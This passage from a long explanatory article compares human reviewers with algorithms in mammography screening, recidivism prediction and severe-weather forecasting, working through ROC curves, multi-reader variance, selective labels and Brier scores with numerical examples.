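Each cut between neighbouring ratings gives an operating point. Counting only the 5s as positive flags 6 of the 40 positives and 1 of the 60 negatives. Including the 4s raises those totals to 14 and 5. The five ratings give four such points, in addition to the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1). Joining all six points with straight lines gives an area under the curve of 0.712, compared with the classifier's 0.675.

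Now throw away the ratings and keep only her yes or no answers. One point is left, at (0.217, 0.55), and the area under the two straight lines that join it to the corners is

(TPR + 1 − FPR) ÷ 2 = (0.55 + 0.783) ÷ 2 = 0.667.

The reader's area under the curve is now lower than the classifier's, although her judgement hasn't changed and her point still lies above its curve. The comparison is unfair because it uses two operating points for the classifier and only one for her. If the classifier is also limited to a single threshold, its area is 0.625, whether the threshold is 0.6 or 0.4.

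The loss comes from ties, which count only half. With a finer scale, she would probably have ranked the positive case above the negative one in more than half of the tied pairs. Fewer categories produce more ties, so more area is lost.

A single point does put limits on the area. If the reviewer's full curve bulges upwards throughout, its area can't be less than 0.667 or more than

1 − 2 × FPR × (1 − TPR) = 1 − 2 × 0.217 × 0.45 = 0.805.

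The classifier's 0.675 is near the bottom of that range. To get a single figure for her area, analysts have to assume a shape for her curve. They commonly assume that her level of suspicion follows one bell curve for positive cases and another for negative cases. If the two are equally wide, her point implies an area of 0.74, but analysts can't check that assumption from her yes or no answers.

*Screening mammography performance according to breast density* reports an AUC of 0.74 for radiologists and 0.80 for an AI model in ordinary screening. The radiologists had a true positive rate of 69.9% and a false positive rate of 22.4%, compared with 67.1% and 7.0% for the model. The one-point formula, which averages the true positive and true negative rates, reproduces both reported areas, so they seem to describe one threshold each. If so, the model's lead comes entirely from its lower false positive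 rate. With about 1.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, the formula also weights a missed cancer roughly 600 times as heavily as a false alarm.

The PERFORMS comparison is fairer, but Taib and colleagues calculated readers' areas with straight lines between at most four points, while the model had a much finer scale. To estimate how much this matters, we can draw the equal-width bell-curve shape through each side's operating point from the ten test sets. The average reader had a true positive rate of 87.5% and a false positive rate of 20.8%, which implies an area of about 0.92. The model, at its developer's threshold, had rates of 88.7% and 12.6%, which implies about 0.95. The unrounded gap is a little over half the reported 0.064. This rough calculation uses averaged rates, which put readers at a disadvantage for the reason given in the pregnancy study. The model probably leads on these test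 sets, but by less than the published difference in area.

### Whether doctors decide by degrees

Oakden-Rayner and Palmer have a more basic objection to curves built from ratings. They argue that doctors rarely estimate their confidence as a number. Doctors decide whether to biopsy or treat, and their training discourages hedging. A study that makes them use a scale measures something they don't normally do, and small changes to an experiment's design can change how well people perform.

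They cite research in which doctors' confidence scores bunched at the two ends of the scale and often bore no relation to how subtle the abnormality was. If that happens, a ten-point scale gives little more information than a yes or no, and the area under the curve shrinks towards the one-point value. They also cite a review of 51 imaging studies with several readers, all of which used confidence scores, including 31 on tasks for which clinicians don't use such scores in practice.

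Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026) make the usual case for ROC curves in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, though not as a direct reply. People can distinguish levels of suspicion even if the final decision is binary. Their thresholds vary from person to person, with how common the disease is, and with the drawbacks and benefits they perceive. A curve separates how well a reader ranks cases from where she sets her threshold, whereas a yes-or-no answer combines the two.

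Both positions can be right, because they concern different quantities. Ratings are useful for measuring what a reader can distinguish, but they are a poor guide to what she will do in the clinic unless the study also records her actual decision. PERFORMS records both the rating and the decision, since a rating of 3 is by definition a recall. The scale is also part of British screening practice, and Oakden-Rayner and Palmer exempt mammography from their complaint.

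The objection is stronger where researchers add a scale for the analysis. A very fine scale reduces the bias from ties but is harder to use. In *Statistical validation of a deep learning algorithm for dental anomaly detection* (2024), dentists rated their confidence in percent, which gave ten operating points, one for each step from 10% to 100%. It is hard to know whether a dentist means anything different by 60% and 70%. A simple check is to show her some of the same images again a few weeks later.

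### Separating readers from cases

The 552 readers produced 552 × 70 = 38,640 judgements of malignant breasts. Treating them all as independent would give an average true positive rate of 90% with a margin of error of 0.3 percentage points, which is far too narrow. There were only 70 cancers, and if the readers tended to miss the same ones, a different 70 might have given quite a different average. If every reader missed exactly the same cancers, the margin would be about 7 points.

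Multi-reader, multi-case analysis is the standard way to deal with this. Every reader judges every case, so the results form a grid with a row for each reader and a column for each case. In outline, the uncertainty in the readers' average AUC has three parts:

variance of the average ≈ (variance between readers ÷ R) + (variance between cases ÷ C) + (variance from particular pairings ÷ (R × C))

where R is the number of readers and C the number of cases. The last part covers a reader who has trouble with a particular case that others find easy.

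The grid lets analysts estimate each source of variance separately. If removing one case raises every reader's AUC, the case was hard for everyone, and its effect counts toward the variance between cases. If only one reader's AUC rises, the effect counts toward the variance from particular pairings of reader and case. When some readers consistently score higher than others on the same cases, the difference counts toward the variance between readers. Analysts can also draw new random samples of readers, cases, and both, and measure how much the average AUC changes each time.

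Adding readers reduces only the parts of the error that involve readers. Suppose readers' true AUCs have a standard deviation of 0.04, and the choice of cases alone gives their average AUC a standard error of 0.02. Ignoring reader-case pairings, the total standard error is √(0.04²/4 + 0.02²) = 0.028 with four readers, and it only falls to 0.020 with 552. Only more cases would lower it further, as they did when PERFORMS researchers went from two test sets to ten.

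An analysis can also use the fact that the model and the readers judged the same breasts. A breast that is hard for both affects both scores, so much of its effect cancels out in the difference between them. Taib and colleagues did not use this pairing when they compared true positive rates. They represented the average reader as one hypothetical reader who found 278 of the 318 cancers, compared that with the model's 282, and reported an odds ratio of 0.89 for missing a cancer, with an interval of 0.55 to 1.43. The formula for two unrelated groups of patients gives the same interval, which is probably wider than it needed to be.

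### Being right for the wrong reason

A model can flag a breast that contains a tumour because of something harmless elsewhere in it. Taib and colleagues therefore scored the readers and the model again, this time requiring them to locate the tumour. The model's AUC fell from 0.942 to 0.929, and the readers' fell from 0.878 to 0.851.

In one breast, the model scored a real tumour at 7, below its threshold, but scored another spot at 15, so the result counted as a success at breast level. Of the 636 people who read the case, 91% found the tumour. In another breast, the model marked a different area and missed an 8 mm mass that 37% of readers found.

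The model failed to locate 13 of the 328 tumours. These were also difficult for people, with a median of 63% of readers missing them, but a substantial minority of readers found them.

### How much the model leaves for readers

In 2022, Leibig and co-authors proposed using an AI model to read mammograms and referring uncertain cases to radiologists. How much this reduces radiologists' workload depends on the range of model scores treated as uncertain, which depends on how reliable the model must be to decide alone.

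Reliability here usually means predictive value. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are positive, and the negative predictive value is the share of dismissed cases that are negative. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) argues that clinicians need these values. A clinic can't use the ROC curve alone to decide which cases to stop reading, but the curve's two rates do determine expected harm once the base rate and the harm of each error are known. The paper therefore goes too far in arguing that the rates are irrelevant to treatment because they are calculated from patients whose disease status is already known.

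*Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the clinic chooses a target for each predictive value and the data determine the two cut-offs. In the invented set, a clinic that accepts a predictive value of 60% for flagged cases and 80% for dismissed ones can let the classifier decide the top and bottom rows, which leaves 40 cases for people. If the clinic requires 90% for both, all 100 cases go to people.

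Kim and colleagues compared two FDA-cleared mammography models on 1,000 mammograms, 40% of which showed cancer. The first model had an AUC of 0.928 and the second 0.882. With reliability targets below 95%, the band shrank faster for the first model. But when no missed cancers were allowed among the dismissed cases, the second model could dismiss 290 women and the first only 167, a difference of 123 (95% interval 87 to 150).

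The reversal is possible because AUC takes every pair of cases into account, while the strictest target depends only on a model's lowest-scoring cancer. The model can dismiss only women who score below that cancer, so a single cancer with a very low score will give it a wide band, even if it ranks most cases very well.

The result is also fragile because a single cancer determines each cut-off. With 400 cancers in the data, the next cancer from the same population has a 1 in 401 chance of scoring below all of them, though the data are compatible with a chance as high as 0.75%. A model set to catch 100% of past cancers may therefore still miss some in future.

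Predictive values also depend heavily on the base rate. *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence System for Breast Cancer Detection* (2024) covers 661,695 examinations in Norway's ordinary screening programme, with 3,807 cancers found at screening and 1,110 found between screenings. More than 99% of the examinations had no known cancer. Kim and colleagues use a 99% target for negative predictive value in a high-volume screening policy, but a rule that dismissed everyone in the Norwegian data would meet that target. A limit on the share of cancers dismissed would be more meaningful. *TRUST* (2026), a paper on dismissing low-risk mammograms, cites a framework by Bernstein and colleagues that weighs the reduction in caseload against the risk of missed cancers.

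Radiologists had also read the thousand mammograms, and they were least accurate on the women whom the models most confidently classified as cancer-free. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to over-call. Under the strictest target, however, this group is chosen so that it contains no cancers, which makes the model automatically right about everyone in it, while a radiologist can only agree or raise a false alarm. The result does show that radiologists were suspicious of many healthy women to whom the models gave low scores, but it isn't a fair comparison of radiologists' accuracy with the models'.

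That kind of disagreement is useful when a model dismisses some cases and a reader judges the rest, because a woman is then recalled only if both flag her. Mastrianni and colleagues prove, for several common ways of modelling how two sets of scores are related, that the combined curve improves as the model and reader agree more on women with cancer and less on women without it. If each would miss 10% of cancers, together they miss 10% when they miss the same ones and 20% when they miss different ones. Among healthy women, the model removes a false alarm only when it dismisses a woman the reader would have recalled. If the model instead recalls its highest-scoring cases without a reader, the pattern reverses.

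An analyst can work out the best and worst outcomes before knowing how reviewers will do on the band. In *The Fuzzy ROC*, Parmigiani (2019) draws ROC charts with bounds for classifiers that leave some cases undecided. In the invented set, if reviewers get every case in the middle row right, the true positive rate is 0.85 and the false positive rate is 0.20. If they get every one wrong, the rates are 0.45 and 0.60. Because the band holds 40 of every 100 cases, the outcome depends almost entirely on the reviewers.

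In *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, Konuk, Welch and colleagues measured how well doctors did on cases where an AI model was unsure. They used ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients, and about 14 doctors had assessed each examination. Doctors also made more errors on these cases, but they made fewer than the model where it was least certain. Sending those least certain cases to doctors gave better results than using either doctors or the model alone, but sending too many made the results worse.

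The best share of cases to refer was 40% with one method of estimating the model's certainty and 5% with another, although the methods performed similarly overall. On images from unfamiliar machines, the combination improved F1, a score that penalises both misses and false alarms, by about 4% and needed 75% less of the doctors' time. Konuk and colleagues report each system at the setting that worked best on the test cases, so a hospital that had to choose its setting in advance should expect worse results. They warn that a threshold chosen on familiar data may not carry over to new hospitals or machines.

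### What enriched test sets cannot show

Test sets are enriched with cancer cases because cancer is rare in screening. At Norway's rate of about 7.4 cancers per 1,000 examinations, a set of 120 women would include about one with cancer. Finding 70 cancers would take more than 9,000 women, too many for any programme to ask hundreds of readers to go through.

Adding cancers to a test set raises the share of recalls that turn out to be cancer, but it doesn't by itself change the AUC, which compares cancers with non-cancers whatever their proportions. On the two PERFORMS sets, about three quarters of the breasts that the model flagged at its developer's threshold were malignant. In the ordinary screening covered by *Screening mammography performance according to breast density*, 1.5% of the model's recalls and 0.5% of the radiologists' led to a cancer diagnosis.

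Readers also behave differently when they know that a set contains many cancers. Taib and colleagues warn that this may have raised the readers' recall rate but is unlikely to have affected the model. Some of the readers' extra false alarms may therefore come from the test conditions rather than from how they normally read. Their AUC should fall less, because recalling more women moves a reader along the ROC curve without necessarily lowering it.

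Choosing difficult cases has a separate effect, which does change the AUC. In 200,000 screening examinations, a model's AUC was 0.955 for the least dense breasts and 0.857 for the densest, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI performs well in breast screening, but density complicates the picture*. A panel that picked more cases with dense breasts would therefore lower the model's AUC. Because PERFORMS organisers choose cases to test people, the cases may not be equally hard for a model.

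Test designers also decide what information the readers and the model receive. PERFORMS gives neither of them a woman's earlier mammograms, which readers normally use to spot changes. In *Artificial intelligence system reduces false-positive findings*, a study of breast ultrasound, ten radiologists received the patient's age and the technologist's notes, while the AI system received only the images. Withholding such information allows a cleaner comparison of image reading, but it removes one of the most likely ways for a reader to contribute information that the model's score lacks.

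Researchers can get closer to ordinary screening by replaying past examinations. *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* replayed records from Victoria, Australia. Using AI as the second reader or as a filter for high-confidence cases raised the true positive rate by 1.9 to 2.5% and cut the number of human readings by 48 to 80.7%. The past readers had never seen the model's output, so the researchers simulated its influence on them. When they assumed that readers would lean towards the model's answer, results became worse in pathways with several readers and better in pathways with one.

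## Laypeople and algorithms predicting reoffending

Two well-known experiments on criminal reoffending used members of the public recruited online as reviewers, rather than trained specialists such as mammogram readers. Neither the reviewers nor the algorithms they were compared with were very good at predicting who would reoffend.

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, compared laypeople with COMPAS, a commercial tool that gives American courts a risk score from 1 to 10 for each defendant. They drew 1,000 defendants at random from the records of 7,214 people in Broward County, Florida. Each of 400 participants read 50 short descriptions, which gave a defendant's age, sex, current charge and criminal record, and predicted whether the person would commit another crime within two years. After every answer, participants learned whether they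 had been right. Twenty people judged each defendant. A second group of 400 also saw the defendant's race, which barely changed overall accuracy. The reference label was a new arrest, so it missed crimes that didn't lead to an arrest.

The average participant was right about 62% of the time, and COMPAS was right 65% of the time when a score of 5 or more counted as a prediction of reoffending. When Dressel and Farid took the majority verdict of the 20 people who had judged each defendant, accuracy rose to 67%. Ranking defendants by the share of people who predicted reoffending gave the crowd an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.70 for COMPAS. Police rearrested 48% of the defendants, so a reviewer who always predicted no reoffending would have been right 52% of the time.

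The crowd's two-point lead in accuracy could easily be chance. Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, report that the crowd and COMPAS gave the same answer for 69% of the defendants. They disagreed on the other 310 or so, where one of them had to be right. The crowd had 18 more correct answers overall, so it was right in about 164 of these cases and COMPAS in about 146. Tossing a coin 310 times would often give a split that uneven. Because the two often erred on different people, at least one of them was right about roughly 81% of the defendants, but nobody knew in advance which one to believe.

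Taking a majority vote also tests the group, whereas a judge at a bail hearing decides alone. Pooling people's votes on each case makes the group better than its typical member because some individual mistakes cancel out. By contrast, averaging the operating points of several doctors made them look worse than they were. With a base rate this close to one half, the one-point formula gives the average participant an area under the curve of about 0.62, well below the crowd's 0.71.

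Individual participants' accuracy ranged from 38% to 80%. In *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, Bansak (2018) takes this as a warning against relying on any single person, but most of that range could be luck. If all 400 participants had the same true accuracy of 62%, their scores over 50 answers would still range from about 41% to 83% by chance.

According to *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), an account from Dressel and Farid's university, Dartmouth, a defendant's age and number of previous convictions are enough to match the accuracy of COMPAS, which uses more than a hundred pieces of information. COMPAS therefore seems to gain little accuracy from the other information. This conclusion is easier to defend than Dressel and Farid's broader one, that their results "cast significant doubt on the entire effort of algorithmic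 recidivism prediction".

### Feedback, base rates and fuller descriptions

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the first experiment had made the task unusually easy for people. It showed them only a few relevant facts, corrected them after every answer, and used a group in which about half the defendants were rearrested. Lin and colleagues varied all three conditions, with 645 participants who made 32,250 predictions about people in four data sets:

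| Data set | Cases | Outcome | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, any crime | 1,000 | Rearrest | 48% |
| COMPAS, violent crime | 1,000 | Rearrest | 11% |
| LSI-R, midwestern state | 311 | Rearrest | 29% |
| LSI-R, southwestern state | 1,954 | Return to prison or jail | 9% |

The LSI-R is another widely used risk tool, based on ten factors such as employment and substance use. The researchers told all participants the base rate and gave feedback to about half of them, chosen at random. In the LSI-R experiments, they also randomly assigned participants to see either a short description or a fuller one covering all ten factors.

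The researchers also had participants choose one of 30 probabilities between 1% and 99% instead of answering yes or no. Participants couldn't choose exactly 50%, so every answer could still count as a yes or a no. Bonuses depended on the Brier score, to encourage honest answers. For a fair comparison, the researchers rounded the algorithms' probabilities to the same 30 values.

On the original data, the new experiment gave nearly the same result as the old one. The large differences appeared when the outcome was rare:

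| Accuracy | Any crime | Violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Participants without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| Participants with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Logistic regression on the same facts | 68% | 89% |
| Saying no every time | 52% | 89% |

(The figures with feedback cover only each participant's last ten answers, after most of the learning.)

Without feedback, people misjudged 40 of every 100 defendants when predicting violent crime. Only 11 of every 100 were rearrested for it, so at least 29 of the 40 errors were false alarms. Participants overestimated the risk even though they had repeatedly read the base rate. Feedback corrected much of this overestimation, because people gradually learned to predict violent crime less often.

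Dressel and Farid's participants performed well more because of the base rate than because of immediate feedback. People who expect about half of all defendants to reoffend make few extra errors when the true figure is 48%, but many when it is 11%. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, attributes the participants' performance to feedback, but that can't be the main reason, since removing feedback on the same data lowered accuracy by only two percentage points.

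For violent crime, COMPAS and the logistic regression were no more accurate than predicting that no one would reoffend, but they could still rank defendants by risk. Lin and colleagues therefore compared rankings as well. They used participants who had received no feedback, because feedback leads people to shift their whole scale as they go, and a 40% early on may then mean something different from a 40% later. These participants ranked defendants less well than the existing tools did in all four data sets. Lin and colleagues calculated an AUC for each participant and averaged the results, whereas Dressel and Farid calculated one AUC for the crowd, which explains part of the disagreement between the two studies.

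Fuller descriptions widened the gap between people and algorithms. In the southwestern data, the half of the cases that participants considered riskiest contained 58% of the people who were later locked up again, compared with 50% for a random half. The LSI-R's riskiest half contained 74%, and the logistic regression's 80%. In the midwestern data, the figures were 57% for participants, 62% for the LSI-R and 66% for the logistic regression. People did about as well with the short descriptions as with the fuller ones, but the model made better use of the additional facts.

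However, the logistic regression had an advantage because its builders fitted it to the outcomes of all the other people in the same data set, while the participants in this comparison saw no outcomes. The LSI-R is a fairer comparison because its makers had fixed its scoring beforehand, and it outperformed the participants by less. Researchers from the earlier study contested the new results, Scientific American reported.

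Judges rarely find out what happened to the people they released, so the condition without feedback is closer to their situation. Lin and colleagues suggest that courts could ask judges to record their risk estimates and then send them the outcomes. This would probably correct a general tendency to overestimate risk. Lin and colleagues are less hopeful that it would help judges distinguish higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones, and their experiment couldn't measure that.

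### Scoring a yes or no with the Brier score

Lin and colleagues could score their participants as forecasters because they asked for probabilities. Most reviewers answer only yes or no, so an analyst must convert their answers to numbers before calculating a Brier score.

The simplest way to compute a Brier score from yes-or-no answers is to treat each yes as 1 and each no as 0. A correct answer then contributes 0 and a wrong answer contributes 1, so the Brier score is the error rate. The reviewer of the hundred invented cases raised 13 false alarms and missed 18 positives, for a Brier score of 0.31. Someone who ignored the cases and always predicted the base rate would score 0.24, so by this measure she did worse, with a skill score of 1 − 0.31/0.24 = −0.29.

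The other way is to replace each answer by the frequency of positives behind it. Of the 35 cases she flagged, 22 were positive, so a yes becomes 22/35 = 0.63. Of the 65 she left unflagged, 18 were positive, so a no becomes 18/65 = 0.28. The Brier score is now

(35 × 0.63 × 0.37 + 65 × 0.28 × 0.72) ÷ 100 = 0.212,

using unrounded frequencies, and her skill score is 0.12. The classifier's is 0.10.

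Both scores are calculated from the same answers. The score of 0.31 treats every answer as a certainty, while 0.212 reflects how useful her answers are to someone who knows her record and discounts them accordingly. A clinic that acts on her word alone should consider the errors behind the 0.31, weighted by the harm they do. The 0.212 is the relevant score for judging whether her answers contain information.

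The second number is too high because the frequencies are scored on the same cases they were estimated from. No other pair of numbers would fit those hundred cases better, so even a reviewer who flagged cases by tossing a coin would almost always get a skill score slightly above zero. Estimating the frequencies on separate cases fixes this.

When cases are scarce, an analyst can leave out each case in turn and estimate its frequency from the rest. A flagged positive is then scored against 21/34, and a flagged negative against 22/34. Among the unflagged cases, the frequencies are 17/64 for a positive and 18/64 for a negative. The reviewer's Brier score rises to 0.221, slightly worse than the classifier's 0.216. Her small lead came from reusing the data. (A difference of this size in a hundred cases would not be reliable in either direction.)

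Converting the reviewer's yes-or-no answers into frequencies cannot recover how sure she was of each one, so every case she flagged gets the same 0.63. If she had given the five ratings from the mammogram example, their frequencies would range from 8/36 to 6/7, and the Brier score would fall to 0.203. But estimating five frequencies takes more data than estimating two. With each case left out in turn, the five-rating score is 0.225, worse than the score for her yes-or-no answers, because only seven cases received the top rating.

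Asking for probabilities avoids this problem, since the reviewer supplies the numbers herself. It also lets an analyst check whether her 70% means 70%, and lets a user apply whatever threshold suits the harm of each error. (One can instead coarsen the machine's probabilities to match the reviewer's categories, as researchers have done with severe-weather outlooks.)

Bansak's reanalysis of the first reoffending experiment shows how much it matters how yes-or-no answers are converted into probabilities. He treated the share of the 20 participants who said yes as the crowd's probability, which gave a Brier score of 0.240. Two statistical models, a logistic regression and a set of boosted decision trees, did better on the same 1,000 defendants, with scores between 0.203 and 0.211 (lower is better). The crowd was overconfident, with too many shares near 0 and 1. Accuracy and AUC don't show this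 because neither measures calibration.

A vote share is not really a statement of probability, as Bansak acknowledges. If 20 people read the same description and each privately puts the risk at 60%, all 20 will say yes, and the share will be 100%. The crowd's majority verdicts can instead be translated into frequencies, using the error rates that Bansak reports:

| How the crowd's votes become probabilities | Brier score | Skill score |
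|---|---|---|
| Majority verdict read as 0 or 1 | 0.330 | −0.32 |
| Share of yes votes | 0.240 | 0.04 |
| Frequency of rearrest behind each majority verdict | 0.221 | 0.11 |
| Statistical models, for comparison | 0.203 to 0.211 | 0.15 to 0.19 |

(With 1,000 cases and two frequencies, reusing the data flatters the crowd by only about 0.001.)

More than half of the gap between the crowd and the models disappears, even though the majority verdict ignores how large each majority was. Most of the gap Bansak found was therefore due to poor calibration, which a court could correct with a table of past results. The models still had a small advantage, as their AUCs of 0.73 to 0.75 on these defendants also suggest.

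### Language models and the same defendants

Both experiments tested tools that are now old. Mallari and colleagues gave the first experiment's descriptions and question to three language models from 2024: GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Mistral NeMo. None was more accurate than the crowd. The best came close to COMPAS, but only when the description included the defendant's race. All three predicted reoffending too often, while the crowd and COMPAS predicted it about as often as police rearrested defendants.

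Mallari and colleagues recorded only yes-or-no answers, so their results can't distinguish poor ranking from a badly placed threshold. Adding a picture, even a blank placeholder with no face, also changed the answers noticeably.

The language models agreed with the crowd on 83% to 87% of defendants, but with COMPAS on only 60% to 67%. Adding the crowd's verdict or the COMPAS score to the prompt improved accuracy, and the COMPAS score helped more. This is consistent with the language models and the crowd already relying on much the same evidence. The extra information also made the models predict reoffending less often, which may explain some of the improvement.

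*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) tests for added information more directly, using data on defendants assigned to different judges. The researchers sorted the defendants into ten groups by the risk that a random forest predicted from the recorded facts. They then checked whether a language model's score explained any of the remaining differences in reoffending, and found no significant effect. The language model was given only the same facts, so it could have helped only through general knowledge about crime. Newer models may have more of this knowledge, but they could still apply it only to what is in the record.

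### Selective labels

All these comparisons require data on who reoffended, which courts can collect only for people they release. If a judge jails a defendant until trial, nobody learns whether he would have reoffended had he been released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for the evaluation come from the system the evaluators hope to improve.

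A judge may have jailed defendants because of something their record omits, such as a threat made in court. Those defendants would then be riskier than released defendants with the same record. If researchers fill in the missing outcomes by assuming that both groups would have behaved alike, they will credit an algorithm that would release the jailed defendants with successes that would not have happened.

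In a study of bail decisions described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Kleinberg and co-authors (2018) used differences between judges to get around this problem. They chose bail because the law in their sample required judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. In sentencing, by contrast, a judge may jail a low-risk offender as punishment, and it would be unfair to count that as a bad prediction. The court also assigned cases to judges at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants.

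For example, suppose two judges each hear 1,000 cases. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants, of whom 180 are rearrested or fail to appear. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 150 do. An analyst takes the lenient judge's 900, whose outcomes are all known, and lets the algorithm jail the 100 with the highest risk scores. If 45 of those 100 were among the 180 failures, 135 failures remain. The algorithm has released as many people as the strict judge, with 15 fewer failures, and the analyst has not had to guess any outcomes.

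The example also shows the method's limits. The algorithm starts from the lenient judge's choices, so it benefits from whatever he noticed about the first 100 people he jailed. The comparison can't show what would happen if the algorithm released someone whom even the most lenient judge would jail. Kleinberg and co-authors tried a range of assumptions about how much riskier such defendants were than their records suggested.

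Simulations suggested that an algorithm could cut crime (mostly failures to appear in court) by up to 24.7%, or instead cut jailing by up to 41.9%. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed more people at every level of risk, rather than concentrating their extra detentions on the riskiest. A model trained to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, which suggests that much of the judges' error was inconsistency.

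In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) handle the missing outcomes with a randomised experiment. Judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, decided whether to require cash bail or to release people on a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The judges saw the recommendation of a risk tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), in a randomly chosen half of about 1,900 cases. The missing outcome here is what a person given cash bail would have done on a signature bond.

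Nobody knows how the people given cash bail would have behaved, so the total number of errors in each half is unknown, but the difference between the halves can still be calculated. Suppose each half has 1,000 people. Without the tool, judges give signature bonds to 600 people who behave well and 150 who reoffend. With it, the numbers are 610 and 130, so 20 fewer reoffenders get signature bonds. Because of the random assignment, both halves should contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released, so if 10 more of them get signature bonds, about 10 fewer get cash bail unnecessarily. The tool has therefore prevented about 30 errors. This calculation works only if the tool affects defendants solely through the judge's decision, so defendants must not know whether the judge saw it.

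In the real experiment, the PSA's recommendations did not significantly change the judges' error rate. Judges agreed with the recommendations about 70% of the time when they hadn't seen them and about 76% when they had.

The experiment had no group in which the tool decided alone, but the data still limit how well it could have done. Judges decided 943 cases without the tool, and its recommendation differed from their decision in 284. In 195 of these, the tool recommended cash bail and the judge gave a signature bond, so the outcomes are known. In the other 89, the tool was more lenient and the outcomes are missing. If fewer than 53 of the 195 people reoffended, the tool would have made more errors than the judges overall, even if it was right about all 89 of the other cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues use both halves of the experiment to derive tighter limits. They conclude that the tool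 alone would have made significantly more errors than the judges in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime, mainly because it recommended cash bail too often. A language model also did worse than the judges.

The algorithm here was very different from the one in the bail study, which may be why the results seem to conflict. Kleinberg and co-authors trained a flexible model on a large set of local cases. The PSA adds up points for nine factors, and a fixed formula turns the result into a recommendation. So Ben-Michael and colleagues compared judges with only one operating point of the tool, and a higher threshold for cash bail would have removed some of its false alarms. Their main measure also counts false alarms and misses equally, which a court might not.

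Some judges seem to know things that an algorithm doesn't. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe work by Angelova and co-authors (2025), who studied 62 judges with the power to overrule an algorithm's recommendations and found that a minority did better than the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release people whose case reports mentioned aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The judges who did worse than the algorithm also used information from outside the score, but they were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which is a weak predictor of whether someone will reoffend or miss a court date.

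## Severe-weather outlooks by forecasters and by machine learning

Unlike most reviewers, weather forecasters give probabilities, so the Brier score suits their forecasts. However, they can use only a few fixed values. At the Storm Prediction Center (SPC), the US government office that forecasts tornadoes, hail and damaging thunderstorm winds, forecasters draw lines around areas where the chance of severe weather reaches a set level. The levels are 5%, 15%, 30%, 45% and 60% for most outlooks up to three days ahead, and only 15% and 30% for outlooks four to eight days ahead. On some days in the four-to-eight-day range, forecasters draw no line and mark predictability as too low.

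Machine-learning systems can give any probability for any point on the map. Two studies led by Aaron Hill, then at Colorado State University, compared SPC outlooks with random-forest forecasts of the same events.

### One to three days ahead

In *Forecasting Severe Weather with Random Forests*, Hill, Herman and Schumacher (2020) trained random forests on nine years of archived forecasts from a global weather model and the storm reports that followed, then tested them on the period from April 2012 to December 2016. The reference label was positive if someone reported a tornado, hail at least an inch across, or a thunderstorm gust of at least 58 mph within 40 km of a point during a 24-hour period. For Day 1, the forests and forecasters predicted each hazard separately.

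The skill scores below measure improvement over climatology, the long-run frequency of severe weather. Hill and colleagues give the forests' scores and the differences between systems. The other two columns are approximate values derived from those figures.

| Outlook | Random forest | Forecasters | Blend of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, tornadoes | 0.029 | 0.042 | |
| Day 1, hail | 0.079 | 0.086 | 0.147 |
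| Day 1, wind | 0.105 | 0.129 | 0.182 |
| Day 2, any severe weather | 0.108 | 0.065 | 0.109 |
| Day 3, any severe weather | 0.089 | 0.044 | 0.092 |

(The Day 2 and Day 3 differences come from a slightly shorter period, starting in September 2012. For tornadoes, the blend gained less than for hail and wind.)

Forecasters did a little better than the forests on Day 1, when they had better information, and clearly worse on Days 2 and 3. Their Day 1 outlook came out at 1300 UTC, an hour into the period it covered, and they could consult recent observations and detailed models that simulate individual storms. The forests used a coarser model run that had started 13 hours earlier.

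For hail and wind, most of the forecasters' Day 1 advantage came in July, the same month the forests had their largest advantage on Days 2 and 3. Hill and colleagues attribute both patterns to the small-scale processes that summer storms depend on. Detailed models help forecasters with these processes on Day 1 but are largely unavailable for later days. The forests had learned from past data how to correct many of the coarser model's errors.

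### What the blend shows about forecasters

The blend is a weighted average of the two probabilities. To set the weights, Hill and colleagues divided the test period into quarters and used each side's skill in the other three. Each side's weight was proportional to 1 ÷ (1 − its skill score). With skill scores this low, the weights are always close to one half. On Day 2, for example, the forecasters get about 0.49 and the forest 0.51. (Hill and colleagues write that the weights lean heavily towards the better side on Days 2 and 3, but their formula does not do that.)

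For hail and wind on Day 1, the blend did much better than either the forecasters or the forest alone, so the two were complementary. Some of the gain over the forecasters may come from calibration, because their areas were too large and averaging with the forest reduced the overstated probabilities. Calibration doesn't explain why the blend also beat the forest, whose hail and wind probabilities were already close to the observed frequencies. The forecasters must have contributed information that the forest lacked.

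On Days 2 and 3, the blend was about as good as the forest alone, which might suggest that forecasters added nothing. The arithmetic of squared error points the other way. If the forecasters get a weight w, then

blend's Brier score = (1 − w) × forest's score + w × forecasters' score − w(1 − w) × D,

where D is the mean squared difference between their probabilities. With nearly half the weight on a clearly worse forecast, the blend should have lost about 0.02 of skill, but the last term made up the loss. The published figures imply that a weight of one quarter on the forecasters would have beaten the forest by about 0.006 on Day 2 and 0.007 on Day 3. These are small gains, and the weight is chosen with hindsight, but even the worse forecaster had something to add.

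### Four to eight days ahead

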